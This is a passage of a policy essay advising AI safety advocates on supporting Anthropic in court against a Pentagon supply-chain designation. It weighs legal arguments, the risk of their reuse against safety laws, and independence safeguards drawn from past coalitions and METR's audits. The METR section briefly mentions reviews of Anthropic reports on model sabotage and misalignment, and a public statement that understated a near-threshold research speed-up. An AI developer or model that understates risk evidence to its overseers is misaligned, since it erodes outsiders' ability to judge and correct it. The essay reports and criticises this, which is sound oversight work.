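Alan Rozenshtein filed briefs for Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit in March and April. Endrias and Rozenshtein (2026) had already dismissed the designation as "political theater" in *Pentagon's Anthropic Designation Won't Survive First Contact with Legal System*. According to University of Minnesota Law School's *Prof. Alan Rozenshtein Interviewed for Understanding AI* (2026), Rozenshtein thought Congress meant § 3252 for foreign companies, and he could find no example of its use.

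The prediction came true in Judge Lin's court for § 3252, but not in the D.C. Circuit, which read § 4713 broadly. The Foundation for American Innovation had told the court that § 4713 also defines the risk in technical and operational terms. A win on statutory grounds is fragile because officials can look for a looser law and Congress can write one.

The same narrowness limits the argument's risk to safety advocates. If Congress required every leading developer to test its models next year, the developers could not use a ruling on § 3252 to challenge the requirement. The risk is greater for officials who apply old laws to new problems. The state attorneys general suing OpenAI rely on general consumer protection laws, and the Commerce Department used export control law against Anthropic in June. Companies will say that legislators never had chatbots in mind. Advocates who want to keep such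 laws usable should argue from the particular words of § 3252, such as "adversary" and "sabotage", rather than claim that courts should generally read regulators' powers narrowly.

The Taxpayer Protection Alliance Foundation (2026), a free-market group, added a riskier claim to the statutory one. It argued that the designation lacked an "intelligible principle", the guidance that Congress must give when it hands a power to the executive. BCLP (2026), the law firm that drafted a similar brief for the foundation in the D.C. Circuit, presented this as one of several reasons to rule for Anthropic. The Supreme Court has struck down statutes on this ground only twice, both in 1935, and it rejected another such challenge in 2025. But a win would help an AI company fight a new regulator required by law to block "dangerous" models, so anyone campaigning for such a regulator should avoid this argument.

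### The government skipped required steps

In the headings of their *Brief of Amici TechNet SIIA CCIA ITI* (2026), four trade associations argued that the department had ignored § 3252's procedure and had barred Anthropic from contracts without the process such a ban requires.

Lin also found a constitutional violation. Under the test she applied, the government must normally hear from a firm before it damages the firm's reputation and takes away something the firm has a legal right to. Anthropic had lost its good name and its right to compete for federal work. The doctrine goes back to a 1971 Supreme Court case about public notices that named people as excessive drinkers and barred others from selling them alcohol.

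A safety regulator could easily meet both conditions. By Lin's reasoning, it should show a lab the unclassified evidence and let the lab answer in writing before announcing that the lab's newest model is too dangerous for federal agencies to buy. Advocates can accept that, because a regulator that hears from the company first will make fewer mistakes and lose fewer appeals.

The main worry about requiring notice is speed. Courts let the government freeze a suspected terrorist group's money before giving notice, because the money could vanish. Lin saw no such urgency in the Anthropic case, partly because the department decides when to install a new version of Claude. A lab about to publish a dangerous model's parameters would be more like the terrorist group, because nobody can recall parameters once they are published. A brief that challenges the lack of notice should acknowledge this exception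 and explain why it did not apply to Anthropic.

A win on procedural grounds can also be short-lived, because the department could give Anthropic a hearing, write a better memorandum and reach the same conclusion.

### The government punished criticism

A rule against retaliation protects advocates as much as companies. The government told Lin that the contract dispute involved no protected speech. She disagreed, citing a 2018 Supreme Court decision that treated a union's bargaining with the government as a matter of great public concern. At the hearing, the government's lawyer would not say whether it could lawfully end a contract solely to stop criticism of the president. A charity with a government grant has reason to worry about that refusal.

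A company could use the same rule against a safety regulator. AI companies make public statements constantly, so almost any investigation will follow one, and the company can say that the timing proves revenge. But Anthropic had more evidence than timing, including hostile language in the official decisions themselves. Lin distinguished a 2026 Ninth Circuit case in which unions challenged a presidential order. Hostile remarks in the accompanying talking points were not enough there, because the order had a legitimate basis in national security and the government would have issued it anyway.

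A regulator can protect itself from retaliation claims by publishing its criteria, treating companies alike and keeping its officials from insulting them online. A law that applies to the whole industry is also hard to describe as revenge on one firm. So for most safety groups, the retaliation argument is worth making, even though companies may later use it against regulators.

Advocates should be careful about how far the free speech argument extends. Calvert (2026) wrote in *Of Free Speech Claims and Supply Chain Risks* that Anthropic's claim depends on punishment for "publicly expressing—and sticking to" its views. Expressing a view is speech, but sticking to it by refusing a contract term may be conduct. Michael Dorf, a law professor at Cornell, drew this distinction in *Is the Government Punishing Anthropic for Speech?* (Dorf on Law, 2026). He thought that punishing a company for refusing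 to be complicit is not automatically punishing speech, but he saw Trump's and Hegseth's insults as evidence that Anthropic's speech was part of the motive.

If a refusal counted as protected speech whenever a company explained its reasons, a lab could later refuse a mandatory safety test, publish an essay about its principles and claim constitutional protection for the refusal.

### A model's design and outputs are speech

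The broadest argument appears in FIRE et al.'s *Brief of Amici Curiae the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression* (2026), the joint brief that EFF and Cato also signed. It runs roughly as follows:

1. People at Anthropic choose Claude's training data and write the principles that shape its answers.
2. Those choices are expressive, like an editor's decisions about what to print.
3. An order to remove a safeguard would make Claude produce material that Anthropic does not want it to produce.
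4. The government would therefore be compelling Anthropic to speak, which the First Amendment generally forbids.
5. National security does not relax the rule, so the government must pass strict scrutiny, which means showing that the order is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest.

EFF (2026) put the conclusion more bluntly, calling the forced removal of guardrails "a clear constitutional violation".

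This argument has some merit. If officials could order a company to make its chatbot praise the president, most people would see that as censorship, even though a machine produced the words. Hegseth had said he wanted a "more patriotic" service, so the worry was plausible.

But the argument that Claude's output is speech fits this dispute badly. The red lines existed only in the contract, so deleting them would have changed what the military had promised but not Claude's output. The government was also a customer. Asking a supplier for a model with fewer refusals is more like a ministry choosing what its hired printer prints than like censoring a newspaper. The supplier may decline, and the government may not ruin it for declining, but a court can uphold both points without deciding whether a model's output is speech.

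### From removing a safeguard to requiring one

FIRE and its co-signers wrote that the government cannot "force AI models to operate absent technical safeguards" any more than it can dictate a newspaper's articles. A company fighting a safety law could use the same argument to claim that the government cannot force its models to operate with safeguards.

The change is easy because the Constitution protects both the right to speak and the right to stay silent, and the joint brief relies on both protections. If a safeguard expresses its designer's values, a law requiring one imposes the legislature's values instead. The co-signers quoted the legal scholar Gilad Abiri, who wrote that requiring companies to train models on particular constitutional principles "could be viewed as a form of compelled speech". Abiri was writing about public control of AI, which many safety advocates want.

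If a legislature ordered every chatbot to refuse to help make nerve agents, a company might object that the law dictates what its model may say. The state would probably win even under strict scrutiny, because preventing mass murder is a compelling interest and the rule is narrow. The state would have more trouble defending a rule against encouraging emotional dependence or giving one-sided answers about an election, because the harm is harder to define and the state comes closer to choosing opinions. So the free-speech argument would weaken rules about everyday harm more than rules against catastrophic misuse.

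Mandatory testing involves a duty to run tests, which resembles an ordinary inspection rule, and a duty to publish the results, which compels speech, especially if the company has to give an opinion on its own product. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, blocked a California requirement that online services assess in written reports whether their designs might expose children to harmful content. The court thought the state was probably compelling companies to express opinions on a controversial subject. An AI company could make the same argument against a duty to publish its view of how likely its model is to cause a disaster. This is a practical concern because SB 53, California's 2025 law on the most advanced models, requires large developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risk.

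If a judge suspends a law while a company challenges it in court, the company may release several generations of models before the state can enforce the law, even if the company eventually loses.

### What the August ruling left open

Lin's First Amendment ruling in the Northern District of California covered what Anthropic told the department and the public about its red lines. In a footnote, the court declined to rule on the company's theories of content and viewpoint discrimination, or on its claim that the government had retaliated against it for petitioning. The ruling did not decide whether Claude's outputs are speech.

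EFF acknowledged that the court had left open whether a company's choices about the use of its technology "are protected speech in their own right". So Anthropic won the California case without the argument that would be most useful against safety laws. Nobody could have known this in advance, and a company's lawyers sensibly raise every argument that might win. An outside group has no such duty and can leave the riskiest argument to the company's lawyers.

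### Replies a regulator can make

Governments have two established replies when companies use free speech arguments against regulation. The first is that courts are more lenient toward rules requiring commercial disclosure. Since *Zauderer*, a 1985 case about a lawyer's advertisements, the Supreme Court has let states require businesses to give customers purely factual and uncontroversial information about their services, if the requirement is reasonably related to a legitimate interest and not too burdensome. Calorie counts on menus are an example. A rule that a company report which tests it ran and how its model scored fits this category fairly well.

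The lenient test fits less well when the law asks for judgements. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit sided with X against a California law that made platforms report how they define and police categories such as hate speech. The court thought those reports revealed opinions on contested subjects, so the lenient test did not apply. Lawfare warned that whether challenges to AI transparency laws succeed can depend on which level of scrutiny a court chooses, and that drafting matters more than many policymakers assume. Legislators can improve their chances by asking for facts, such as test scores and incident dates, before asking for a company's assessment of what is dangerous.

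The other reply is that the state may regulate conduct even when the conduct involves words. Price-fixing is illegal, for example, even though executives agree to it by talking. Courts generally allow a law to burden speech incidentally if it aims at something else and does not burden speech much more than necessary. Rules on securing model files or running tests before release aim at conduct, but a rule that forbids a chatbot to discuss a subject aims at speech, so it needs a stronger defence.

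Regulators can also question whether a model's output is its developer's speech, since developers often cannot predict what their models will write. In 2024, Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked whether a platform makes an expressive choice when it hands moderation to an AI tool. Companies that claim their models' output as protected speech should also expect courts to ask about liability. If ChatGPT's answers are OpenAI's own speech, OpenAI should find it harder to avoid responsibility when an answer defames someone.

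### xAI's challenges to state laws

These arguments are already in use. California's AB 2013, in force since 1 January 2026, requires developers of generative AI to publish a high-level summary of their training data. xAI sued just before the law took effect. *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)* (Sokhansanj, 2026) describes the company's claims that the law forces it to speak and to disclose trade secrets. Sokhansanj calls the law modest but thinks the case is worth following because xAI's constitutional arguments could return in later cases.

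On 4 March, Judge Jesus Bernal found that xAI had not shown it was likely to succeed and refused to block the law while the case continued (PPC Land, *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law*, 2026). xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, which heard the appeal on 18 November and had not published a decision by 28 November (Popular AI, *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, 2026).

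The case also shows how arguments from one AI company's lawsuit can be used in another's. Although xAI had lost its motion before Bernal, FIRE and its co-signers cited his decision in June in support of Anthropic, because he had applied First Amendment scrutiny to an AI company's claims. If the Ninth Circuit rules for xAI, its decision will bind the California federal courts, including Lin's. A broad win for Anthropic in the same appeals court would also have helped xAI.

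Two other AI companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, were working to comply with AB 2013, according to CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026). This is reassuring about Anthropic, but an advocate who helps Anthropic establish a constitutional right also helps establish it for xAI.

Not all free speech groups agree with xAI. The Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, which defends free expression, filed a brief supporting California. It argued that governments should have "substantial leeway" to require accurate information about commercial products, according to its *Public Needs Greater Transparency into How Generative AI Systems Are Built*. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology also filed in support of the state, with 28 scholars and civil society groups, according to Surveillance Technology Oversight Project's *xAI LLC v. Bonta* (2026).

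xAI has also taken the argument beyond California. In April 2026 it sued Colorado over a law against discrimination by AI systems, and the Justice Department intervened on its side. Colorado replaced the law in May. The administration had prepared for such cases in December 2025, when Trump ordered officials to identify state AI laws that might force developers to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment. The same government that told Lin there was no speech at issue in its dispute with Anthropic was thus willing to use free speech against the states.

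### NetChoice and Character.AI

NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Google and Meta, has challenged many state laws on social media. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court said that platforms express themselves when they select and arrange other people's posts. The joint brief for Anthropic relies heavily on that decision. But the Court sent the Texas and Florida cases back without striking down either law, because the lower courts had not examined everything the laws covered. It also left open how to treat algorithms that only respond to users' behaviour.

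NetChoice's record since then is mixed. In September 2025 the Ninth Circuit let California enforce most of a law limiting personalised feeds for children, but blocked a rule about displaying "likes". The panel thought that some algorithms convey a company's own message while others just give users what they seem to want, so courts have to look at each system. FIRE and its co-signers cited this decision too, for its comparison of some algorithms to human editors. In August 2025 the Supreme Court let Mississippi enforce an age-verification law for social media while NetChoice's challenge continued, although Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote that the law was probably unconstitutional.

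The closest case on chatbots is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia sued the maker of Character.AI after her 14-year-old son, who had formed an intense attachment to one of its chatbots, killed himself in 2024. The company argued that the First Amendment barred her claims. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway, in Florida, let most of the case proceed and said she was not prepared, at that stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was speech. She allowed the company to raise its users' right to receive speech. In January 2026 Character.AI and its co-defendant Google agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families, so no appeals court ruled on the question in her case.

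That leaves OpenAI free to argue in the suits over ChatGPT that a chatbot's answers are protected speech. If a court held that they are fully protected, the attorneys general could still pursue the company for false advertising, because the First Amendment does not protect misleading claims about a product. But they would have a harder time holding it responsible for what ChatGPT told a suicidal teenager.

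### Wording a brief for the next case

Whether this risk should stop an advocacy group from signing depends on the group's other goals. EFF has argued since the 1990s that computer code is speech, and FIRE opposes many limits on expression, whoever imposes them, so both want broader First Amendment protection. A group that campaigns for mandatory safeguards needs the government to be able to require them, and broader protection would weaken that power.

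Such a group can test a draft by replacing Anthropic with the company it would most like to regulate, and the Pentagon's demand with the law it would most like to pass. After the swap, the group could still accept "The government may not punish a company for criticising it" and "Congress limited this power to cases of sabotage". It could not accept "The government may not dictate how a model behaves", because that argument would also defeat its own bill.

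An advocate who still wants to defend models against political interference can make a narrower argument, that the government may not favour one opinion over another. This would apply to an order to make Claude more patriotic, but not to a rule that every model must pass the same test for helping to build biological weapons. The argument is untested in the Anthropic case, and companies would still dispute which safety rules favour a viewpoint. Rules on bias or misinformation would be the most open to this challenge.

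The group can also limit its support in the brief itself. It could add a footnote saying that it takes no position on whether a model's outputs are speech, and that it believes legislatures may require AI companies to test their models, report the results and install safeguards. A judge may ignore the footnote, but a company that later cites the brief against a safety law will have to explain it.

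## Keep the ability to criticise, and know when to leave

A footnote limits what a company can do with one brief, but the dispute may run for months after an advocate files it. In that time the company will release models, lobby and change its policies, and some of this will deserve criticism. Few groups will decide well how to respond in the middle of a campaign, with their new ally asking for patience. They should decide before they first support the company in public, when they can still walk away without losing anything.

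### Terms to settle before helping

| Term | What it guards against |
|---|---|
| A written scope that names one issue, such as the § 3252 designation | Support on a legal point growing into support for the company's whole programme |
| No new money from the company, its executives or its staff during the dispute | A gift that looks like payment, or becomes one |
| A public list of existing ties | An opponent revealing them first |
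| No company veto over anything the advocate publishes | Silence that outsiders cannot see |
| Continued criticism on other issues, which the terms name | A habit of holding back until the dispute ends |
| An end date | An alliance that continues because nobody wants an awkward conversation |
| Conditions for leaving, fixed in advance | Each new disappointment seeming too small to act on |

A group that files its own brief doesn't need the company to agree to these terms. It can adopt them as its own rules and publish them, so that supporters and journalists can point out a breach. A group that plans a joint campaign should ask the company to sign them. That way it finds out whether the company will promise to tolerate criticism before it commits itself.

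The ban on new money should last about a year after the dispute, since a company can reward an ally later. Some groups would have to close if they refused every gift from Anthropic's staff. They could instead freeze those gifts at the previous year's level and say so publicly.

Disclosing ties to AI companies matters even when a group's work is good. SaferAI, a non-profit that scores AI companies on their safety practices, has lowered Anthropic's score three times, though Anthropic still ranks first. According to *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, SaferAI's main funder is Jaan Tallinn, the early Anthropic investor, and an Anthropic researcher sits on its advisory board, but SaferAI publishes no conflict-of-interest policy. The falling scores suggest these ties have not made SaferAI lenient, but readers need to know about them to judge Anthropic's first place properly.

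The company can fairly ask to see a draft, because it may spot factual errors or details that would help an attacker. The group can allow five working days for corrections and keep the final decision on what to publish. It should also refuse any clause against disparaging the company. In 2024 Anthropic admitted that it had put such clauses in some severance agreements, and it released the former employees who had signed them.

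### EFF and the Global Network Initiative

The Global Network Initiative (GNI) began in 2008 as a forum where technology companies, human rights groups, academics and investors could work out how to respond to government demands for censorship and users' data. Computerworld's *NSA surveillance revelations prompt EFF resignation from Global Network Initiative* lists Google, Microsoft, Yahoo and Facebook among its members in 2013. The forum relied on confidential discussion. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) explained in its resignation letter, quoted in Help Net Security's *EFF leaves the Global Network Initiative*, that human rights experts were expected to describe the dangers facing vulnerable groups, and companies were expected to be frank about how far they could protect users.

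That exchange stopped working in June 2013, when Edward Snowden's leaks revealed surveillance programmes involving several of the companies. American secrecy law barred the companies from discussing the orders they had received. EFF, a member from the beginning, resigned that October, citing a "fundamental breakdown in confidence" that the companies could speak freely about their own systems. It would no longer sign joint statements when the other signatories might be hiding important facts.

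The Global Network Initiative held that the companies and their critics should fight the secrecy together. In July it had joined a letter, organised by its member the Center for Democracy & Technology, demanding more openness about surveillance (Global Network Initiative, 2013). In November, after EFF left, it signed a second letter asking congressional leaders to reform the surveillance laws (Global Network Initiative, *Civil Society Groups and Tech Companies Call for Surveillance Reform*, 2013). The Center for Democracy & Technology stayed, and its choice was reasonable too, because the companies had not chosen this secrecy and wanted it to end.

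EFF's choice looks better when you consider that the initiative also assessed whether its members followed its principles. In January 2014 it announced that Google, Microsoft and Yahoo were complying, but conceded that secrecy had kept the assessors from seeing how the companies handled national security orders. Advocates can still campaign alongside a company that is barred from disclosing such orders, but no one can honestly certify its compliance.

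Anthropic's allies face the same difficulty. Employees with security clearances can't tell an outside group what the military does with Claude, and the company can't see much of it. An advocate can therefore say that Anthropic's contract contained two limits, but shouldn't vouch that anyone complied with them.

A second member left for the more ordinary reason that the initiative was expanding too soon. In *NYU Center for Business and Human Rights resigns its membership*, Labowitz and Posner (2016) objected that it was agreeing terms for admitting telecom companies before it had the resources, staff or governance it needed. When a coalition grows faster than its ability to check its members, those that haven't earned its good reputation benefit from it too.

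### Access Now and the Partnership on AI

Amazon, Facebook, Google, DeepMind, IBM and Microsoft launched the Partnership on AI in 2016 to develop good practice with academics and campaigners. Access Now, the digital rights group that later filed in support of neither party in Anthropic's case, resigned in October 2020. It had found that civil society's role was shrinking, and that the partnership had not changed the companies' attitudes or led them to consult campaigners systematically. By then it also favoured an outright ban on facial recognition and similar tools for mass surveillance, which large technology companies were unlikely to accept.

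In the partnership's defence, its founders gave companies and outsiders equal numbers of board seats and said that it did not intend to lobby governments. It also published a critical report in 2019, which concluded that American courts should not use existing risk-scoring software to decide who stays in jail before trial. But the founding companies mostly did not sell that software, so the report did them little harm. Facial recognition was a harder test, because Amazon was selling it to police forces until June 2020.

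Access Now left because of a lack of results, not because of censorship or a scandal. A lack of results is easy to miss from one meeting to the next, and an end date is the best protection against that. Suppose a group joins a company's advisory forum for a year and writes down at the start that it wants the company to publish its refusal rates for government users. After twelve months it can check whether the company has done so. Without the date and the target, the group can always tell itself that the relationship is still developing.

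### Open Markets and New America

New America, a think tank in Washington, housed a team called Open Markets, led by Barry Lynn, which campaigned against monopolies. Google, its executive chairman Eric Schmidt and his family's foundation had given New America more than $21 million since 1999, and Schmidt had chaired the think tank's board until 2016. On 27 June 2017 the European Commission fined Google €2.4 billion for favouring its own shopping service. Lynn posted a statement praising the decision and urging American officials to act too.

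The New York Times reported two months later that Schmidt had told New America's president, Anne-Marie Slaughter, of his displeasure. The statement disappeared from the website and returned within hours. Days later Slaughter told Lynn that his team had to leave. Lynn attributed the decision to Google's funding. Slaughter wrote to him that it was "in no way based on the content of your work" and cited his refusal to meet the institution's standards of openness and collegiality. She called the claim that Google had lobbied for the removal false, and Google said that it respected the independence of the groups it funds. The team became the Open Markets Institute, outside New America.

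Slaughter may well be right that Google never asked for anything, but in 2016, before a conference on monopolies that Lynn was organising, she emailed him that New America was trying to expand its relationship with Google, and urged him to "just THINK about how you are imperiling funding for others". A funder doesn't need a veto if the head of the organisation is already worried about losing its money. So a company's promise not to interfere with publications protects a group only if the group could also survive losing the company's money. A large organisation can't solve the problem by confining the grant to one team, because that team would still have an interest in keeping critics elsewhere in the organisation quiet, as Lynn's colleagues on other projects did.

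### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR, a Californian non-profit that tests the most advanced AI models, has combined access with public criticism for longer. In a May 2026 review, METR found that an Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research (METR, 2026). One problem was that the company cited a staff survey with a small sample and loosely framed questions.

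Anthropic did not retaliate. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 times or three times would not have surprised them. They guessed that AI caused roughly 80 per cent of the increase.

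METR's access let it make a criticism that no outsider could have made. In August Anthropic had said publicly that AI made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version of the same report, in which the company's central estimate was just below two. The company thought that figure was more likely too high than too low, but that a speed-up of more than two was plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the company's main indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more.

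Anthropic's public sentence was not false, since it matched the company's central estimate, but it made a close call look like a clear one. That mattered because the company's safety policy sets a threshold for this kind of acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the early-warning threshold.

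METR also criticised the terms of its own work. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens by stating that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers go faster. METR had kept the right to reveal that redactions had happened and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of what it could and could not discuss. Brinsa reports that Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, acknowledged that the redactions made the work harder to check.

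A safety advocate can't dismiss Anthropic's reason, because publishing a recipe for faster AI research would speed up the race that most advocates want to slow. A company that wanted to protect its commercial lead would give the same reason, though, and readers can't see the passages that would tell them which motive mattered more. The record of earlier reviews gives some idea of what is normal:

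| METR's work in 2026 | What the companies withheld from the public |
|---|---|
| March review of Anthropic's report on sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 | Five passages, all of which METR had read |
| Pilot assessment of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, February to March | Nothing further that was important to the conclusions, except where the report noted it |
| October review of Anthropic's section on misalignment | Nothing, though Anthropic could have vetoed the review |
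| November assessment of Anthropic's research speed | Most of the evidence that METR found most informative |

The first entry comes from METR (2026), the second from METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, and the third from Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. The jump in November is probably largely due to the subject, since the speed of research is more sensitive than most topics. If the next assessment, on a less sensitive subject, has as many gaps, an advocate should treat that as a warning.

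### Independent money and borrowed access

METR refuses money from AI companies. It also turns down donations made or directed by employees of the companies building the most advanced models, a much stricter rule than most of the field follows. Its donors include the Audacious Project (a funding initiative housed at TED), the Pew Charitable Trusts and individuals from the trading firm Jane Street. It also earns a small part of its income from a contract with the European AI Office.

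The rule does not remove every connection. METR uses a significant amount of free computing credit from the companies it studies, and it has received money on the recommendation of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which Tallinn backs. One member of the team that assessed Anthropic had discussed a job there and declined an offer. METR disclosed this, and a colleague without the conflict reviewed that person's work, according to Bot Mutiny. The disclosure lets readers of the assessment decide how much this matters.

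*Who Funds the Watchdogs* argues that independent funding did not solve METR's problem, because METR now needs access from companies instead of money. Companies grant this access voluntarily. During the autumn assessment, Anthropic could decline individual requests, and midway through, the company dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and improving its models. Safety advocates would particularly like to know that division. METR noted in its report that its willingness to criticise the redactions could affect its future access to companies.

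On 15 October, two weeks before the assessment ended, Anthropic said in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it was giving a METR team access like an employee's, that METR would publish its results, and that evaluators should hold no equity in the companies they evaluate. It had also signed a White House accord in which companies pledged to work with outside evaluators. But Anthropic can withdraw from a voluntary pledge, as it did from its promise to pause.

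A member of METR's staff has raised a deeper objection. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, written in her own name six weeks before the assessment came out, Cotra (2026) argued that nobody can develop safety standards while relying on opaque judgement. A financial auditor can read confidential accounts and publish a short opinion because accountants largely agree on how to check a company's books. Cotra points out that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control. Other researchers therefore need the evidence as well as the conclusion, and METR's November report could not give them most of it.

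When a company won't consent to disclosure, a government can compel it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, credits Anthropic for allowing the investigation and would accept the redactions in return, but he also suggests that Congress subpoena the company for the full report. A subpoena could obtain evidence that METR saw but cannot publish. It would also give that evidence to politicians, some of whom may side with the Pentagon against Anthropic, so a group that supports a subpoena should ask for closed hearings and clear limits on how the evidence is used.

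METR evaluates Anthropic but does not campaign for it. A group that defends the company in court would be more closely tied to it than METR is, and would have no stream of published findings to show that it can still criticise. The group can copy METR's rule on donations and its habit of announcing what the company withheld, but it can't assume that readers will trust it as much as they trust METR.

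### Warning signs that a group can count

Studies of capture explain why most groups that lose their independence do not notice, so a group needs measures that don't depend on how its staff feel. The simplest is to compare its ratio of critical to supportive statements about the company before and after the alliance. The count should leave out statements about the dispute with the government, because the alliance is bound to produce supportive ones.

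Suppose a group published twelve statements about Anthropic in the year before the dispute, nine critical and three supportive. That is a ratio of three to one. In the following year it publishes six of each. If three quarters of its statements were still critical in the long run, luck alone would produce six or fewer critical ones out of twelve in about one year in eighteen, so the group should look for another explanation. A fall from nine to seven would mean much less, because luck would produce seven or fewer about one year in six. (Both figures assume that the statements are independent, and they are only roughly so, since one bad incident can prompt several.)

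The company may also have behaved better. To check, the group can make the same count for OpenAI, and for a comparable organisation that has no alliance with Anthropic. If that organisation has become no less critical of Anthropic, and the group no less critical of OpenAI, the alliance is the most likely cause of the change.

The ratio doesn't count events the group never commented on. To track these, the group can ask an outsider to keep a dated list of events that a neutral reader would expect it to discuss. An outsider should do this because staff may leave out events they would rather forget. For Anthropic in 2026, the list would have included the end of the pause pledge in February and the redactions in November. The group then records whether it commented on each event and how many days it took.

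Besides updating its list of financial and staff ties to the company, the group can record:

- the number of drafts the company saw before publication, and how many conclusions changed afterwards
- the number of requests for information that the company refused
- joint statements on subjects outside the written scope

None of these figures proves capture. A changed conclusion may mean the company caught a mistake. After Anthropic commented on the October review, METR changed some wording and improved its methods but did not alter any conclusion. The group should still publish the figures once a year, because it is more likely to act on them if it knows they will be public.

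### When and how to leave

The conditions for leaving should describe events, so that two people who disagree about the company would still agree on whether they had happened. "If we lose confidence in Anthropic" fails that test. A group supporting Anthropic against the designation could write that it will stop if:

1. Anthropic signs a contract that permits either of the uses it refused, or that forbids them only when they are "intentional".
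2. Anthropic asks the group to delay or soften criticism on another subject.
3. Anthropic cites the group's support when it opposes a safety law.
4. Anthropic fails to answer a written question about whether a limit still applies within 30 days.
5. The full D.C. Circuit rules on the case or declines to hear it, unless the group's board votes to continue.

The fourth condition draws on EFF's experience and applies even when the law prevents the company from answering. The group would then leave without accusing anyone of bad faith. The last condition is an end date, so those who want to continue the alliance would have to justify doing so.

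Someone who did not negotiate the alliance should decide whether a condition for leaving has been met. The staff who run the campaign will have friends at the company and months of work to defend, so they will easily find reasons to call the latest breach minor. A board member with no part in the campaign can review the list of conditions every quarter.

A group that ends its alliance with a company can still defend the principle behind it. If Anthropic weakened its surveillance limit in a settlement, Congress would still have meant § 3252 for sabotage, and the government would still have been wrong to punish criticism. The group's brief stays in the court file, so the group should publish a short explanation of why it left and which of its arguments it still stands by. EFF and Access Now both made their reasons public, so the remaining members could judge whether those reasons applied to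 them.

The strongest reason to stay is that departures remove the members most willing to object. The economist Albert Hirschman argued in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) that complaints carry more force when the person complaining could leave, but that if the most demanding people leave at the first disappointment, those who remain will put up with more. The Partnership on AI presumably became more comfortable for its member companies after Access Now left. A group with influence over a company should therefore threaten to leave before doing so, by naming the condition the company is about to breach and giving it a few weeks to respond. A group that has never changed what the company does has no influence to lose by leaving.

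Leaving need not be permanent either. Thirteen years after EFF left a standing body that included Google, it signed the brief for Anthropic alongside Chamber of Progress, whose corporate partners have included Google. That brief covered one case and did not commit EFF to anything afterwards.

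## Work the decision through on two other disputes

An advocate who has judged the government's act, the company's likely conduct and the danger to its own independence still has to weigh them against one another. A simple rule is to give support only if

w × V > d × I + r × P

- *w* is the chance that the support changes the outcome.
- *V* is the safety value of the better outcome.
- *d* is the share of its future influence that the advocate would lose.
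- *I* is the value of that influence.
- *r* is the chance that someone reuses the argument against safety rules.
- *P* is the harm that would follow.

Any common scale works for *V*, *I* and *P*. The numbers below are invented, and compare joining a shared brief for a company like Anthropic with filing a separate, narrower one.

| | Joint brief | Separate narrow brief |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit, w × V | 0.01 × 100 = 1.0 | 0.008 × 100 = 0.8 |
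| Lost influence, d × I | 0.02 × 40 = 0.8 | 0.005 × 40 = 0.2 |
| Reuse of the argument, r × P | 0.01 × 30 = 0.3 | 0.002 × 30 = 0.06 |
| Total cost | 1.1 | 0.26 |
| Result | Fails | Passes |

The joint brief is slightly more likely to change the ruling, but it ties the advocate to its co-signers and to every argument in the text. Its narrow failure of the test means little, because it would pass if *w* were 0.012 instead of 0.01, and nobody can estimate a judge's reactions that precisely. The separate brief would pass even if its chance of mattering were a third of the estimate, so an advocate can rely on that result.

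### Where the rule misleads

One person usually supplies all six numbers, and their feelings about the company bias most of the estimates toward the same conclusion. Suppose an admirer of Anthropic sets *w* and *V* a quarter too high and *d* and *r* a quarter too low. No single error is large, but together they raise the joint brief's benefit to 1.56 and cut its cost to 0.83, so a brief that should fail passes with a benefit nearly twice its cost. The best protection is to have someone who dislikes the company estimate the numbers separately, and then to argue about the ones that differ most.

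Groups that share friends and funders also tend to reach similar judgements, so agreement among ten of them does not amount to ten independent checks. Officials may treat their briefs as if they came from a single group, though each group risks its own credibility.

The rule treats *w* and *r* as separate, but if a brief persuades a judge, its argument may end up in the ruling, where other companies can use it. The rule also assumes that a group loses nothing by staying silent. A free speech group that ignored an obvious case of retaliation would lose influence, so its *d* might even be negative.

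The most serious mistake is to assume that the company's victory is the better outcome. An advocate who is 70 per cent sure that it is, and thinks being wrong would do as much harm as being right would do good, should use a *V* of 40 (0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 100) instead of 100. The separate brief then barely passes. At 60 per cent, *V* is 20 and the brief fails. This adjustment matters most when the government may be the more cautious party, as it may be in a dispute over codebreaking.

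### The NSA and cryptography research

Much of the encryption that protects the internet relies on mathematical problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. In 2026, researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI separately found weaknesses in some of that mathematics while testing unreleased models. VandeHei (2026) reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the two companies and, to a lesser extent, Google told the government they had not broken encryption but plausibly could with enough computing power.

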